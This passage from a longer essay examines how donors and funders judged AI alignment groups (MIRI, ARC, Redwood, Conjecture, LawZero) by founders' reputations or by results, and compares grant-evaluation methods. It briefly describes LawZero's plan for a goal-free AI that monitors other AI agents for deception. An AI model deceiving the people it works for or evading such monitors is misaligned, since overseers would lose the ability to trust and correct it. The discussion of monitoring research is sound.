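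A commenter then offered an explanation for the disagreement. He was sympathetic to causal decision theory, which says the rational action is the one expected to cause the best results. But he wouldn't build an AI that always followed this theory, because building a different kind might cause better results. He thought philosophers were asking what makes a decision rational, while MIRI was asking what procedure to put into a machine, so both could be right. Another commenter thought the two questions were the same, and that a theory has a problem if, by its own standard, its followers should abandon it. He also thought MIRI wasn't very good at talking to philosophers.

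Because the paper was published, critics soon found a specific weakness in it, a MIRI researcher conceded the point, and readers understood the dispute much better, although the critics didn't settle which theory is right. Nobody outside the institute could scrutinize the replacement for gradient descent in this way.

### How Larks evaluated a secretive institute

The most persistent outside evaluator was a pseudonymous writer called Larks, who reviewed alignment research for donors every year from 2016 to 2021. Larks compared what each organization had produced with what it had spent, as a financial analyst would compare companies. Larks read papers and mostly ignored workshops and outreach, which are harder to measure.

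Even before the policy, Larks worried that MIRI might go on to produce valuable work that was "increasingly illegible from the outside". *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity*, where Larks raised this concern, covers research from 2017 and notes that MIRI had posted many of its results on a technical forum without turning them into papers. MIRI would seem to be speeding up to someone who counted the forum posts, but would seem to have had a poor year to someone who counted papers.

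A year later Larks found that MIRI had published almost nothing in 2018. Larks didn't want donors to push researchers into revealing something dangerous. But an institute might also publish nothing because it had produced nothing, because its staff enjoyed believing they had exciting secrets, or because it had something to hide. In the next year's review, Larks accepted that MIRI's researchers seemed intelligent and so probably believed in what they were doing, but pointed out that talented, reclusive teams have often spent years on pointless work.

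Larks considered a few solutions. Donors could fund secret research by people whose moral code they understood and completely trusted, but Larks didn't think the staff of MIRI, or of many other groups, met this standard. Alternatively, a few large donors could read the private work and vouch for it to everyone else, which seems the most practical solution. Larks remarked that if MIRI was already doing this, it hadn't said so publicly.

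The policy also went against Larks's general advice that people who know a new organization well should fund it, and that older organizations should have enough visible results to attract money from strangers. MIRI was 18 years old in 2018, and strangers were becoming less able to judge it.

In 2019 MIRI reported that its progress had been slower than it had hoped. Larks gave this little weight, reasoning that such reports mostly reflect how well an organization promotes itself. That is a good reason not to rank MIRI below a more boastful group, but a weaker reason to ignore a change in MIRI's own reports from one year to the next, since the same people were writing them.

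Many donors never read Larks's reasoning. Slate Star Codex's *A Maximally Lazy Guide To Giving To Charity In 2019* recommended Larks's comparison and told readers who only wanted the favourites to search the page for "conclusions". A reader who did this relied on a blogger's judgment of Larks and Larks's judgment of MIRI, and Larks could see only MIRI's public work. MIRI had cautioned that year that the work it was showing donors might not be representative. This was a fairly healthy deference cascade, because Larks published the reasoning and gave MIRI little credit for work that nobody could see.

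### What donors said they were trusting

In a long comment under Larks's review of 2019, a MIRI supporter wrote that he wasn't worried the organization would abuse its secrecy. He had failed for years to understand its earlier research, until Garrabrant and his colleague Abram Demski explained it in a way he could follow. Most of the time he had spent on the older papers now seemed wasted to him, so he didn't mind if MIRI again went three or four years without trying to explain itself.

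He also relied on MIRI's annual reports, and the disappointing 2019 report reassured him. He would have been more suspicious if Soares had told everyone that things were going great. Without such reports, he would have feared finding out after five years or so that MIRI had "increasingly realised this research is doomed". Open Philanthropy's support hadn't been a major factor for him.

He had some reason to trust MIRI. He had waited for an explanation once before and eventually got one, and MIRI's openness about slow progress is a reasonable sign of honesty. Both are evidence that MIRI would tell him if the project failed, but not much evidence that it would succeed.

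Another argument in the discussion was that secrecy had changed little, because hardly anyone checked MIRI's work when it was public. Most academics weren't interested, and the few outsiders who did engage, such as Paul Christiano, tended to say they didn't see why it would work. Someone replied that Open Philanthropy had evaluated the work. Open Philanthropy's 2016 evaluation had kept MIRI from getting roughly $1 million a year, so one funder's careful review can matter more than most academics' lack of interest.

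A researcher whom MIRI funded proposed the simpler rule of judging the institute by its public output and treating the private work as a kind of overhead. If the public work justified the whole cost, a donor could give without forming a view about the rest. MIRI spent a little over $7.4 million in 2020. It named two pieces of theory as its most interesting public work that year: Garrabrant's way of describing agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings, and a framework by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel for reasoning when the truth may not be among the possibilities one has considered. MIRI also published essays and papers on other subjects, but a donor would have needed to value this kind of theory very highly for the rule to favour giving.

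Small donors kept giving to MIRI after it became more secretive, though nobody knows how much they would have given if it had been more open. MIRI reported that its first fundraiser after the announcement raised $946,981 from 345 donors, above its first target of $500,000 but short of its second, $1.2 million. It set a goal of $1 million for the next fundraiser and said that donors' support over the previous two years had helped it double its research team.

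One of these donors asked for advice in 2021, in *What is the most effective way to donate to AGI XRisk mitigation?* The donor wanted to support mathematical or engineering research and was giving to MIRI, which looked best for the moment. The first reason the donor gave for favouring MIRI was that it had pioneered the field. By then MIRI had announced that its main research project had failed.

### Open Philanthropy's support in 2020

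Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $4.38 million in 2020, according to MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020). The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $903,000, and everyone else gave about $1.1 million. Open Philanthropy therefore provided more than two thirds of the money, and it gave three and a half times the annual amount of its 2017 grant.

A smaller donor needed to know what Open Philanthropy had seen before taking its larger grant as a sign that MIRI's private research was going well. Open Philanthropy had assessed logical induction confidentially in 2016, so it could in principle have done the same with the newer work. If its staff had read that work and been impressed, their grant would have been the best evidence available to anyone outside MIRI. If they were relying on their 2017 case for MIRI, the larger sum reflected the same opinion as before, and a donor who already knew that opinion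 shouldn't have counted it again.

### MIRI's own verdict

In November 2018 Soares wrote that none of the leaders expected the new research to fail soon, and that some hoped it would eventually make it possible to work on the whole list of basic alignment problems. In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky still had enough hope in it to make it their main work.

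MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) led with this as the institute's biggest update of the year. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others moved on to different experiments. Larks later reported that most of the engineers had left. MIRI kept working on agent foundations, including problems like Garrabrant's.

In one way, this was an unusually good test of the founders' research judgement. The ideas were Yudkowsky's, Soares's and Fallenstein's own, they had all the information, and nobody can dismiss the episode as a 21-year-old's mistake. But Soares had described the work as blue-sky research from the start. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people with excellent judgement succeed at projects this ambitious 20 percent of the time, and people with poor judgement 5 percent of the time. A donor who started out 50 percent confident that the founders' judgement was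 excellent should drop only to 46 percent after one failure.

The forecast that the research wouldn't die soon is more informative, because the leaders were confident about something they knew better than anyone, and they were wrong within about two years. They had been too optimistic about their own ideas, as Yudkowsky had been about his first plans for an AGI, but this time they noticed fairly quickly and said so.

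Soares was unsure why the project had failed. MIRI might have carried it out badly, the problem might have been too hard, or the underlying theory might have been wrong. A donor would want to know the reason, because a very hard problem would support Yudkowsky's pessimism about alignment, while the other two explanations would count against MIRI's research. Outside experts might have helped identify the reason, but they had no research to examine.

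After the failure, MIRI's leaders remained pessimistic about most proposals in the field, and expected that whatever they did next wouldn't look much like the work that was popular elsewhere. This is consistent, since the failure of one approach doesn't show that a different one will succeed. But they had chosen their project partly because they thought the alternatives were worse, so its failure gave donors a reason to trust that comparison a little less, including the leaders' low opinion of the alternatives.

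MIRI spent about $17 million from 2018 to 2020, according to Larks's figures for 2018 and 2019 and its own for 2020. An unknown share of that went to the undisclosed projects of 2017, which were its largest focus but not its only one. Secrecy protected the research from outside judgement, so no outsider could tell donors during those years that it was going badly. MIRI's reputation helped it keep raising money.

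But MIRI's leaders, who benefited from this protection, ended it themselves. They could have gone on reporting steady progress for years, and hardly anyone could have contradicted them. MIRI also held no formal fundraiser that winter, because it wanted to wait until its plans were solid enough to present to donors. An institute trying to live off its reputation would have acted differently. Still, donors shouldn't have to depend on leaders' honesty. It kept the mistake from lasting longer, but it couldn't help donors recognize the mistake in 2018 or 2019.

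Larks's opinion of MIRI hardly changed after the announcement, because Larks had given MIRI little credit for the secret research. That approach worked well here, though it would have been unfair to MIRI if the research had succeeded.

MIRI's finances improved anyway. Larks estimated that by the end of 2021 it had about $30 million in cash and pledges, enough for roughly five years, thanks to some large cryptocurrency donations. A publicly admitted failure didn't stop these gifts, but without knowing the donors' reasons, we can't conclude that they were ignoring results. Cryptocurrency prices had risen enormously, which made some of MIRI's supporters much richer, and a donor might also have given because MIRI was honest or because it was still working on agent foundations.

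### From research to persuasion

MIRI's leaders grew less hopeful over the next few years, as Yudkowsky's post about dying with dignity and Soares's remarks on low morale showed. In 2024 the institute put policy and public communication ahead of research. Commenters on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* welcomed the change. One had long hoped for it because he thought nobody would solve the technical problem fast enough. He also asked whether people MIRI had probably recruited for their technical knowledge and optimism about solving alignment could adapt to work that needs quite different skills. Another admired the humility the decision must have required of one of the field's oldest and most prestigious groups.

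The second reader had a point, but someone can be humble about a failed research program and still be bad at influencing governments. MIRI's record in mathematics is little evidence of how well it can do that. Its long history of explaining the danger to the public is more relevant, as is Open Philanthropy's 2016 complaint that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had often put AI researchers off.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that argues for halting the race to build superhuman AI. By then MIRI no longer had an agent foundations team. Its recent funding has come from small donors, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Dustin Moskovitz. A donor in 2026 can therefore read much of what she is paying for, which she couldn't do in 2019. Most of the book's argument is also what Goldman called exoteric, so she can judge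 much of it without trusting Yudkowsky and Soares.

A donor can more reasonably count Yudkowsky's fame in this decision than in the earlier ones, because fame can get a book reviewed and its author invited to speak to politicians, whereas it has no bearing on whether a theorem is true. The donor should also look for signs that the publicity is changing what governments and companies do, since a book can sell well without changing any decision about AI.

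## Have other founder-led alignment groups been judged by reputation or by results?

MIRI's history might owe more to its unusual research than to its founder's fame. Four later groups, the company Conjecture and three nonprofits, also worked on alignment under well-known leaders, and outsiders have judged them in quite different ways.

| Group | Source of its leaders' reputation | Early money | Early staff |
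|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center (2021) | Paul Christiano's research on training and supervising AI | Less than $10 million for its theory team by mid-2023 | 3 theorists in 2023 |
| Redwood Research (2021) | Standing among alignment researchers | $10 million in 2021 and about as much again in 2022 | 6 to 15 researchers |
| Conjecture (2021) | Connor Leahy's work on freely available language models | About $10 million in 2022 | 4, then at least 22 within about a year |
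| LawZero (2025) | Yoshua Bengio's research on deep learning | Nearly $30 million at launch | 15 researchers |

Like other new groups, all four had to raise their first money before they had results, so a donor can't fault them for that. She can ask whether the founder's earlier achievements resembled the proposed work, and how long people were prepared to wait for results.

### Christiano and the Alignment Research Center

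Christiano ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI before he started the Alignment Research Center (ARC). He had helped develop a method of training AI systems from people's comparisons of the systems' behaviour, a method companies later used to turn language models into chatbots. He had also proposed methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

ARC's best-known early work posed a problem called eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get an AI to report what it knows when its trainers can't check the answer. ARC's researchers worked on it by playing both a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who describes a situation in which the method would fail. Outsiders can play the breaker without trusting Christiano, and ARC offered cash prizes for their proposals.

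In 2023 one sympathetic researcher imagined a cynic asking what ARC's theorists had achieved beyond some nice ways of framing problems. He answered that their process made sense and might one day produce a very important result. Another group of critics, who were much harder on Redwood and Conjecture, trusted ARC because of what Christiano had done before. They said they would be far more excited about ARC per person even if Conjecture copied ARC's process exactly.

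That is deference to a founder, but it is based on a record in roughly the same kind of research. The critics also limited it, saying they would have been disappointed not to see more concrete successes if ARC had employed ten times as many theorists and spent close to $10 million. This seems about right, since funding three people while they look for something is fairly cheap.

These are the opinions of a few people in the field, and they are much weaker evidence than the reviews Open Philanthropy commissioned of MIRI's papers. ARC has also changed since then. Its team for testing dangerous capabilities became a separate organization, METR, in 2023, and Christiano left for the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024.

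### Redwood's first $20 million

The critics who admired ARC posted under the name Omega. Their series, *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023), covered organizations that had received more than $10 million a year. It began with Redwood, which does experimental research on AI models. Nate Thomas was Redwood's chief executive, and Buck Shlegeris was its chief technology officer.

According to the critics, Redwood had little or no track record beyond its founders' reputation when Open Philanthropy gave it $10 million in 2021. Christiano endorsed it as "unusually aligned with my sense of what is important", but he had proposed one of its first projects and sat on its board. Ajeya Cotra, who praised its engineering, worked at Open Philanthropy. Nate Soares of MIRI, where Shlegeris had worked for two years, thought it was among the best places to do alignment research with machine learning.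 All three knew the team, so their praise was better informed than praise from a distance, but a donor shouldn't have counted them as three independent judges.

By 2023 Redwood had received just over $21 million. About $14 million was for its own work, and the rest paid for a large office it shared with other groups. The critics thought Redwood had done some useful research, but not enough for the money. They rated its best paper no higher than a paper written mainly by two independent researchers and another paper by two doctoral students. They admitted picking the best outside work for this comparison, but they had also picked Redwood's best.

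They also compared Redwood with the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, which received about $3 million a year. They wrote that Redwood had 3.5 times as much money but that its output wasn't 3.5 times better. That ratio seems to include the money for the office. It falls to about 2.2 if one counts only the $6.6 million a year that the critics say went to Redwood's own operations and research. But they also thought that only half of CHAI's researchers worked on existential risk, and leaving out half of CHAI's budget would raise the ratio to 4.4. Redwood also paid salaries two to three times as high as academic ones. Output per dollar therefore depends heavily on what one counts, and the critics' only measure of output was their own opinion of the papers.

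In a later comment, they estimated that Redwood could have produced research at least as good for $4 million to $8 million over two years. They thought Redwood had spent 25 to 30 percent of its money expanding projects before it had an agenda it was confident in.

Critics complained that Redwood had few senior machine learning researchers. Its most experienced one had spent four years at OpenAI, which they considered comparable to having just finished a doctorate. Someone objected that many research scientists in the field didn't start with doctorates in it because it is so new. Jacob Steinhardt, who advised Redwood, thought Shlegeris was a stronger researcher than most people with such doctorates, though weaker than them at experiments. Some of the critics raised their opinion of Shlegeris after reading this, so a respected researcher's opinion influenced even people who were trying to judge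 by output.

The critics' last main charge was that Redwood was too close to its funder, Open Philanthropy. Two of Redwood's leaders had current or past relationships with an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, and a Redwood board member was married to another grantmaker there. One of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives also sat on Redwood's board. Many Open Philanthropy staff worked from Redwood's office, and Open Philanthropy paid Redwood for the space. A commenter replied that funders often take board seats and that it is responsible to do so.

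Thomas answered publicly and conceded a lot.

| The critics' claim | The response |
|---|---|
| Redwood produced too little | Thomas agreed that the rate was too low, and largely blamed organization and management |
| It grew too fast | Thomas agreed and called this its most important error |
| It didn't know the earlier research well enough | Thomas disagreed; Steinhardt thought unfamiliarity had caused some delays |
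| The critics had identified its best work | Thomas thought a different project was substantially more important |
| It had too few senior researchers | Thomas didn't address this; Steinhardt defended Shlegeris |
| It was too close to its funder | Thomas didn't address this |

Thomas also recalled that Holden Karnofsky and Cotra had warned him several times about growing without a clearer idea of what research Redwood wanted to produce. So the close ties gave Open Philanthropy's staff a good view of the problem, but Redwood still expanded. An outsider who saw only the grants wouldn't have known about the warnings.

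### A project that its own leaders stopped

In its first big project, Redwood tried to make a model avoid one kind of bad output with extremely high reliability. In September 2022, half a year before the critique, its staff wrote that they had fallen "well short" of that target. They tried simpler versions for several months and then gave up.

Redwood's leaders said the project had failed and moved on to other work, which is good evidence against the idea that reputation protects a failing program. They could easily have presented the project as a success, because Redwood had prominent supporters and a friendly funder, and a leading conference had accepted a paper from the project.

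Steinhardt, who advised on the later stage, thought Redwood should have reached that decision in one or two months, but he denied that choosing the problem had been a mistake. He worried that the critics' way of judging research would make any ambitious program look bad, because after a project fails, anyone can explain why it was bound to fail. People had advised him against several of his own most successful projects. The critics replied that they objected only to how Redwood had tackled the problem, not to the choice of problem, and said they would make this clearer in the post.

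Redwood has since moved to other research, some of it with Anthropic, so a donor in 2026 has several more years of work to judge. Two of its leaders, Shlegeris and Greenblatt, also discussed the early period at length in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, which runs nearly four hours and covers other subjects too. Shlegeris was glad to have some of that history on the public record.

### Why the critics stayed anonymous

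The Redwood critique was written mainly by two technical researchers, one with more than four years' experience in AI safety. They wanted to sign it but thought this would be "professionally unwise", and they told readers not to assume that they were unbiased or had nothing to gain. Omega estimated that the work took at least 50 hours.

Their caution is understandable, because Redwood shared its office with staff from its main funder and several other alignment groups. A researcher who criticized Redwood by name might have been criticizing future colleagues and the reviewers of her next grant application. About ten people had told the critics that they felt pressure to conform or defer there, though the critics admitted that complaints about atmosphere were hard to evaluate.

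Anonymity has obvious drawbacks. *Against anonymous hit pieces* appealed to the principle that accused people have a right to face their accuser, and warned that people could abuse anonymous posts calling for an organization to stop hiring or lose its funding. A reader who can't tell whether a critic works for a rival can't use Goldman's test for interest and bias. She can still check the arguments and public figures, but has to take claims from confidential sources on trust.

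If researchers are afraid to sign their criticisms, a donor also shouldn't read much into the absence of signed ones. In *Omega's Shortform*, a commenter called Oli strongly disagreed with the series' critiques of both Redwood and Conjecture, but wanted more people to examine organizations this way.

### Conjecture and the case for patience

Connor Leahy founded Conjecture in London with Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour. In 2019, as an undergraduate, he had announced a copy of GPT-2, then OpenAI's newest language model. His copy was weaker than OpenAI's smallest version, and he publicly explained his mistakes. He later helped found EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built large models and released them for anyone to use. When he started Conjecture, he had shown that he could organize people and build models, but he had few results in alignment.

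Connor Leahy's reputation seems to have impressed investors more than alignment funders. Most of Conjecture's $10 million came from technology investors, while the best-known funders in effective altruism mostly turned the company down or gave much less than it had asked for.

The second post in *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* was harsher than the first. Its authors, one technical researcher and one person without a technical background, wrote that all of Conjecture's published research combined wouldn't meet the standard of a workshop paper (a short, often preliminary publication), and they advised people to work almost anywhere else in AI safety. They also alleged, partly from confidential sources, that Conjecture had described its aims differently to investors and to the alignment community. A researcher who knew people at the company had heard that Leahy was quite open with investors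 about his concern with catastrophic risk, and outsiders can't tell which account is right.

Conjecture's leaders called the post a "hit piece" and refused to answer it point by point. They objected to its focus on Leahy and said that much of it came from private discussions in 2022, which the critics denied. They also thought the critics were punishing Conjecture for opposing the big AI companies. But they agreed that Conjecture's research output had been weak, and pointed out that they had already written this.

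They had also acted on it. In November 2022 Conjecture replaced its first agenda with one called cognitive emulation, which aims to build AI systems that reason in human-like steps. Several researchers on the old agenda left. An incubator for new alignment researchers had also closed, after the person running it concluded that it hadn't achieved its goals. As at Redwood, the leaders changed course before the critics published their criticism. However, Conjecture kept the details of the new plan private, and under its secrecy policy only Leahy could see every project, which left outsiders in much the same position as MIRI donors in 2019.

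The researcher who defended Leahy also argued that the critics had judged Conjecture too early. Conjecture was looking for rare big successes and starting a new short project about every two weeks, and a group that works this way will usually have little to show until a project succeeds. Rohin Shah asked how funders were then supposed to choose which groups to fund. Anyone can claim to be pursuing rare successes, so a funder needs some reason to expect one from this particular team.

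To illustrate how patient a donor should be, suppose each project has a 10 percent chance of a big success at a good group and a 2 percent chance at a poor one. A donor who starts out evenly divided should put the chance that the group is good at 40 percent after five failures and 15 percent after twenty. At one project every two weeks, twenty projects take less than a year. The real chances for such short projects are surely lower, so she should learn more slowly, but she should still learn something from the failures.

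One of Conjecture's results looks better in hindsight. Its researchers had published preliminary work on sparse autoencoders, a tool for separating a neural network's internal activity into parts that people can understand. The defender said that this and another short project had led several independent researchers to change direction. In October 2023, four months after the critique, Anthropic published a widely read study using sparse autoencoders, and they became one of the most popular tools in the area. The critics seem to have underrated this work, but its lead author had already left Conjecture, so it counts in favour of the early research and not the agenda that replaced it.

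The defender had also said that telling people not to work somewhere requires an extremely high standard of evidence. Shah replied that nobody would complain if someone publicly called Conjecture a great place doing great work and gave no details. The defender changed his mind and accepted that praise and criticism should meet the same standard. This applies to every group here, because when praise needs less evidence than criticism, a founder's reputation tends to rise whatever his group produces.

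### LawZero's money and output

Yoshua Bengio shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his work on deep learning. He launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. Its first donors included Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, the Future of Life Institute and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn (Waters, 2025, *Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI*).

Bengio wants to build what he calls Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts things without having goals of its own. It could monitor AI agents and flag signs that they are deceiving people. His plan at the launch, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, was to demonstrate the method first, which would help him persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a version as large as the leading systems. He thought that size was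 essential because a monitor has to be at least as smart as the agent it watches.

LawZero raised money quickly. The Gates Foundation gave it a grant in August 2025 for work on safety benchmarks and algorithms (LawZero, 2025), and LawZero's total funding passed US$35 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* that by February 2026 the Canadian government had signed a letter of intent to back LawZero, which was planning to grow to more than 200 staff. In September Canada and Germany promised up to C$300 million, roughly six times what LawZero had reported raising a year earlier. Canada's share is C$150 million and Germany's is €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* (in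 Polish).

LawZero's most prominent output in that time was theoretical. In July 2026 it released a paper with a new mathematical framework, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presented it as a formal safety case for Scientist AI. LawZero also lists a non-technical overview, which argues that a system can understand the world to any depth without preferring any particular outcome.

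Ottawa signed its letter of intent at least four months before the July paper came out, so the published paper can't have persuaded the Canadian government to back LawZero. Officials may have seen earlier work, though, and the paper may have affected the final sum. A formal argument shows only what follows from its assumptions, and LawZero needs the new money to find out whether a very large trained system would satisfy them. Bengio therefore seems to have won the money to scale up because of the theory and his standing, before any demonstration at the size he considers essential.

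LawZero (2026) described the C$300 million award as a sign of strong confidence in its technical approach, but the ministers quoted in its announcement gave other reasons as well. Canada's AI minister stressed the country's own AI capacity, and its industry minister mentioned jobs. Germany's digital minister praised the mathematically grounded approach but also spoke of technological sovereignty. Governments can reasonably fund all of these aims, so the award gives donors much weaker evidence that Scientist AI will work than its size suggests.

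Bengio's own confidence is also weak evidence. In January 2026 he told the journalist Sharon Goldman that his new research had made him more optimistic "by a big margin" (*AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*, 2026). He may be right, but MIRI's leaders were also hopeful about their new ideas in 2018.

LawZero has had no public examination like Redwood's or Conjecture's, so nobody yet knows how it would respond to one. It does publish its theory, and LawZero's *Team* page lists the founder of METR, which tests what AI systems can do.

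### Do academic and community standing buy the same latitude?

The two kinds of standing appeal to different people. LawZero tells job applicants that its scientific direction comes from "the most cited AI researcher in the world". A minister or a large foundation can understand that credential without reading anything about alignment, but hardly any minister would know why Christiano's opinion of Redwood mattered.

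Within the alignment community, academic standing has sometimes counted for less. In the discussion of Redwood, Steinhardt said he was disappointed that Open Philanthropy hadn't funded some academics he considered obvious choices, and he suspected a bias against academia. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker replied that she hadn't rejected them but had been slow to contact them because she was busy with other grants. She accepted that she had probably also given those calls a lower priority because she disagreed with Steinhardt more broadly about how well academic culture finds the truth and how much it had helped alignment. Redwood, whose leaders Open Philanthropy's staff knew well, had received $10 million in its first year.

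Outside that community, famous scientists can raise far more money. Safe Superintelligence, the for-profit company that Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, raised $1 billion in 2024, within months of its founding and before it had a product. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, raised $1.03 billion for a company less than three months old, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). LeCun's company isn't an alignment group, so investors evidently fund eminent AI researchers whether or not they promise to work on safety.

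The sums are hard to compare fairly because far more money was available for AI in 2025 and 2026 than when Redwood started, and governments had become much more worried about AI. Yudkowsky might also have raised more if he had founded MIRI in 2025.

Bengio's record is arguably a better guide to LawZero's work than Yudkowsky's essays were to MIRI's theorems, because Bengio has spent decades finding methods that work in real neural networks. But most of his citations are for work on making networks learn well, and he is now trying to guarantee that a network has no goals, which nobody has done. Christiano's record matched ARC's work more closely, and ARC asked for much less money than LawZero.

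LawZero could also repeat the mistake that Thomas regretted. Redwood ran into trouble growing to about 15 researchers without a clear account of what they should produce, and LawZero plans to employ more than 200 people. LawZero has a better reason than Redwood did to expand early, because a monitor for the most capable AI systems may be impossible to test at a small scale. But it could still show that a smaller Scientist AI catches deception in today's weaker agents, and its funders could ask for that evidence before it hires most of the new staff.

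## Which evaluation methods reduce the influence of a famous name?

If LawZero's funders tied most of their money to a small working demonstration, Bengio's reputation would have less influence on what they funded. Editors and funders have tried several other ways to limit the influence of a famous name, but most address only part of the problem.

### Hiding the author's name

Anonymous review is the most direct method. The experiments by Huber, Tomkins and their colleagues suggest that it can remove a sizeable bias, at least for some papers.

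Anonymous review works poorly if reviewers can guess who wrote the paper. In 2016, reviewers would have guessed that a paper on logical uncertainty that mostly cited MIRI's technical reports came from MIRI. Alignment researchers also often discuss drafts in public before submitting them. A funder could get around this by sending the mathematics, without a name on it, to outsiders who have never heard of the author. It could ask insiders, who will probably recognize the author anyway, only about the work's relevance.

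A donor paying for future work also needs to know who will do it. Under a compromise that the US National Institutes of Health adopted in January 2025, reviewers give numerical scores to a proposal's importance and rigour, but say only whether the team and its facilities are adequate. The agency hoped this would reduce reputational bias. Reviewers still see the names, so some of the bias probably remains in the other scores.

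### Writing down predictions first

Before the work starts, a group and its funder can agree on and record what the group expects to finish and how likely that is. The record makes it harder for an eloquent founder to present whatever happened as a success. MIRI did something similar when it predicted how reviewers would receive its papers.

Suppose a group gives itself an 80 percent chance of reaching each of five milestones, but reaches only one. If its estimates were right and the milestones were independent, it would have less than a 1 percent chance of reaching so few. A donor can see that something is wrong without understanding the research.

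The drawback of milestones is that groups may choose easy ones or stick to a plan that has stopped making sense. Logical induction, for example, grew out of MIRI's discovery that two simpler methods didn't work together, and nobody would have promised a funder that discovery in advance. A sensible rule might let a group replace a milestone if it explains why before the deadline. Some goals would still be too vague to score, probably including MIRI's "deconfusion".

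### The S-process

If several judges score an application before they discuss it, the first confident speaker can't set everyone's opinion. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants to individuals and young projects, chose its April 2019 grants through a mixture of independent voting and discussion (*April 2019*, 2019).

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a more elaborate system, called the S-process. The "S" stands for simulation, and Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations* credits its design to Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka. In recent rounds Tallinn has provided the money. It works roughly like this:

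1. Groups apply. To be sure of a place in the round, a group needs a "speculation grant", a faster payment that one of a number of trusted individuals can approve.
2. The fund and Tallinn choose the evaluators, called recommenders. In 2025 there were twelve: six on a main track, and three each on tracks concerned with fairness and freedom.
3. Each recommender skims the eligible applications and studies some of them properly.
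4. For each of those, the recommender draws a curve showing how much good another dollar would do, depending on how much the group has already received.
5. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their curves.
6. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values letting each of them direct more money. Software simulates many ways of dividing the budget among them.
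7. Each recommender's share goes wherever that person's curves say the next dollar will do most good. A simulated recommender, whose curves average everybody else's, also gets a share.
8. Tallinn makes final adjustments, and the fund publishes the results.

Few donors state their deference weights as explicitly as Tallinn does in the sixth step. But the recommenders know who the applicants are and see each other's opinions before finalizing their curves, so the scores are only partly independent.

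The process is also designed to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about. Suppose each of six recommenders has an independent 20 percent chance of being swayed by a founder's reputation. There is a 74 percent chance that at least one will be swayed, but only about a 2 percent chance that a majority will be. An obscure group whose work only one evaluator in five can appreciate has the same 74 percent chance of finding a supporter. The S-process therefore protects unusual research better than it removes the influence of prestige, although one admirer can give away only his or her own share.

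The amounts recommended for MIRI varied widely between tracks and between years. In 2025 the fund recommended $1,607,000 for MIRI, of which $1,561,000, or 97 percent, came from the freedom track (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). The main track recommended $46,000, and the fairness track and the averaged recommender recommended nothing. In 2024 the fund recommended only $54,000 for MIRI, all from the freedom track (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024). At least two of that track's three recommenders served in both years.

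Most of the 2025 money was a pledge to match other people's donations to MIRI. A small donor might have taken the pledge as the endorsement of a twelve-person panel, when it was mostly the opinion of at most three people. The fund deserves credit for publishing the breakdown, which lets donors avoid this mistake. (Soares and Bourgon of MIRI were both recommenders on the main track that year. The track's small recommendation suggests that they didn't steer much money to their own institute, but they were helping to judge groups that compete with it for donors.)

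The process also takes a lot of time. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, a recommender from the 2026 round complained that the job took much more than the promised 30 hours. The fund had asked recommenders to spend an hour glancing at 150 to 200 applications and rating their interest in each, or 18 to 24 seconds per application. The recommender thought they had read none of the applications in full, and that colleagues often worked from AI summaries. Nobody was responsible for following an applicant from year to year. The fund pointed out in reply that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 applications and could divide up the detailed work. Even so, a familiar name probably has the most influence when someone has 20 seconds to decide whether to keep reading.

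The same critic thought the resulting grants were moderately good, probably worth more than half of what a better system could achieve with the money. Applicants wait about five months for a decision, although the fund says speculators approved more than $8 million in faster grants in April and May 2026.

### Checking whether old grants delivered

A funder can also review what its grants achieved after a few years. Sempere (2021) did this in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* for 23 grants that were at least two years old.

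| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

The evaluator relied mostly on quick internet searches and his own judgement, and left out five further grants because of possible conflicts of interest. Eleven of the 23 grants had done at least as well as expected. He could find little about six others, which had received more than a third of the money, so the share that met expectations could be anywhere from 48 to 74 percent. At first he was inclined to treat the lack of information as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find.

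Even a clear success can be hard to value. The fund had given Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about alignment, and their average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but he couldn't tell whether the videos had led anyone to become a researcher or donor.

He observed that people who had already done the kind of work they were applying for seemed to perform significantly better. This came from a small sample and one person's ratings, but it fits the idea that a track record should count most when it is in the same kind of work.

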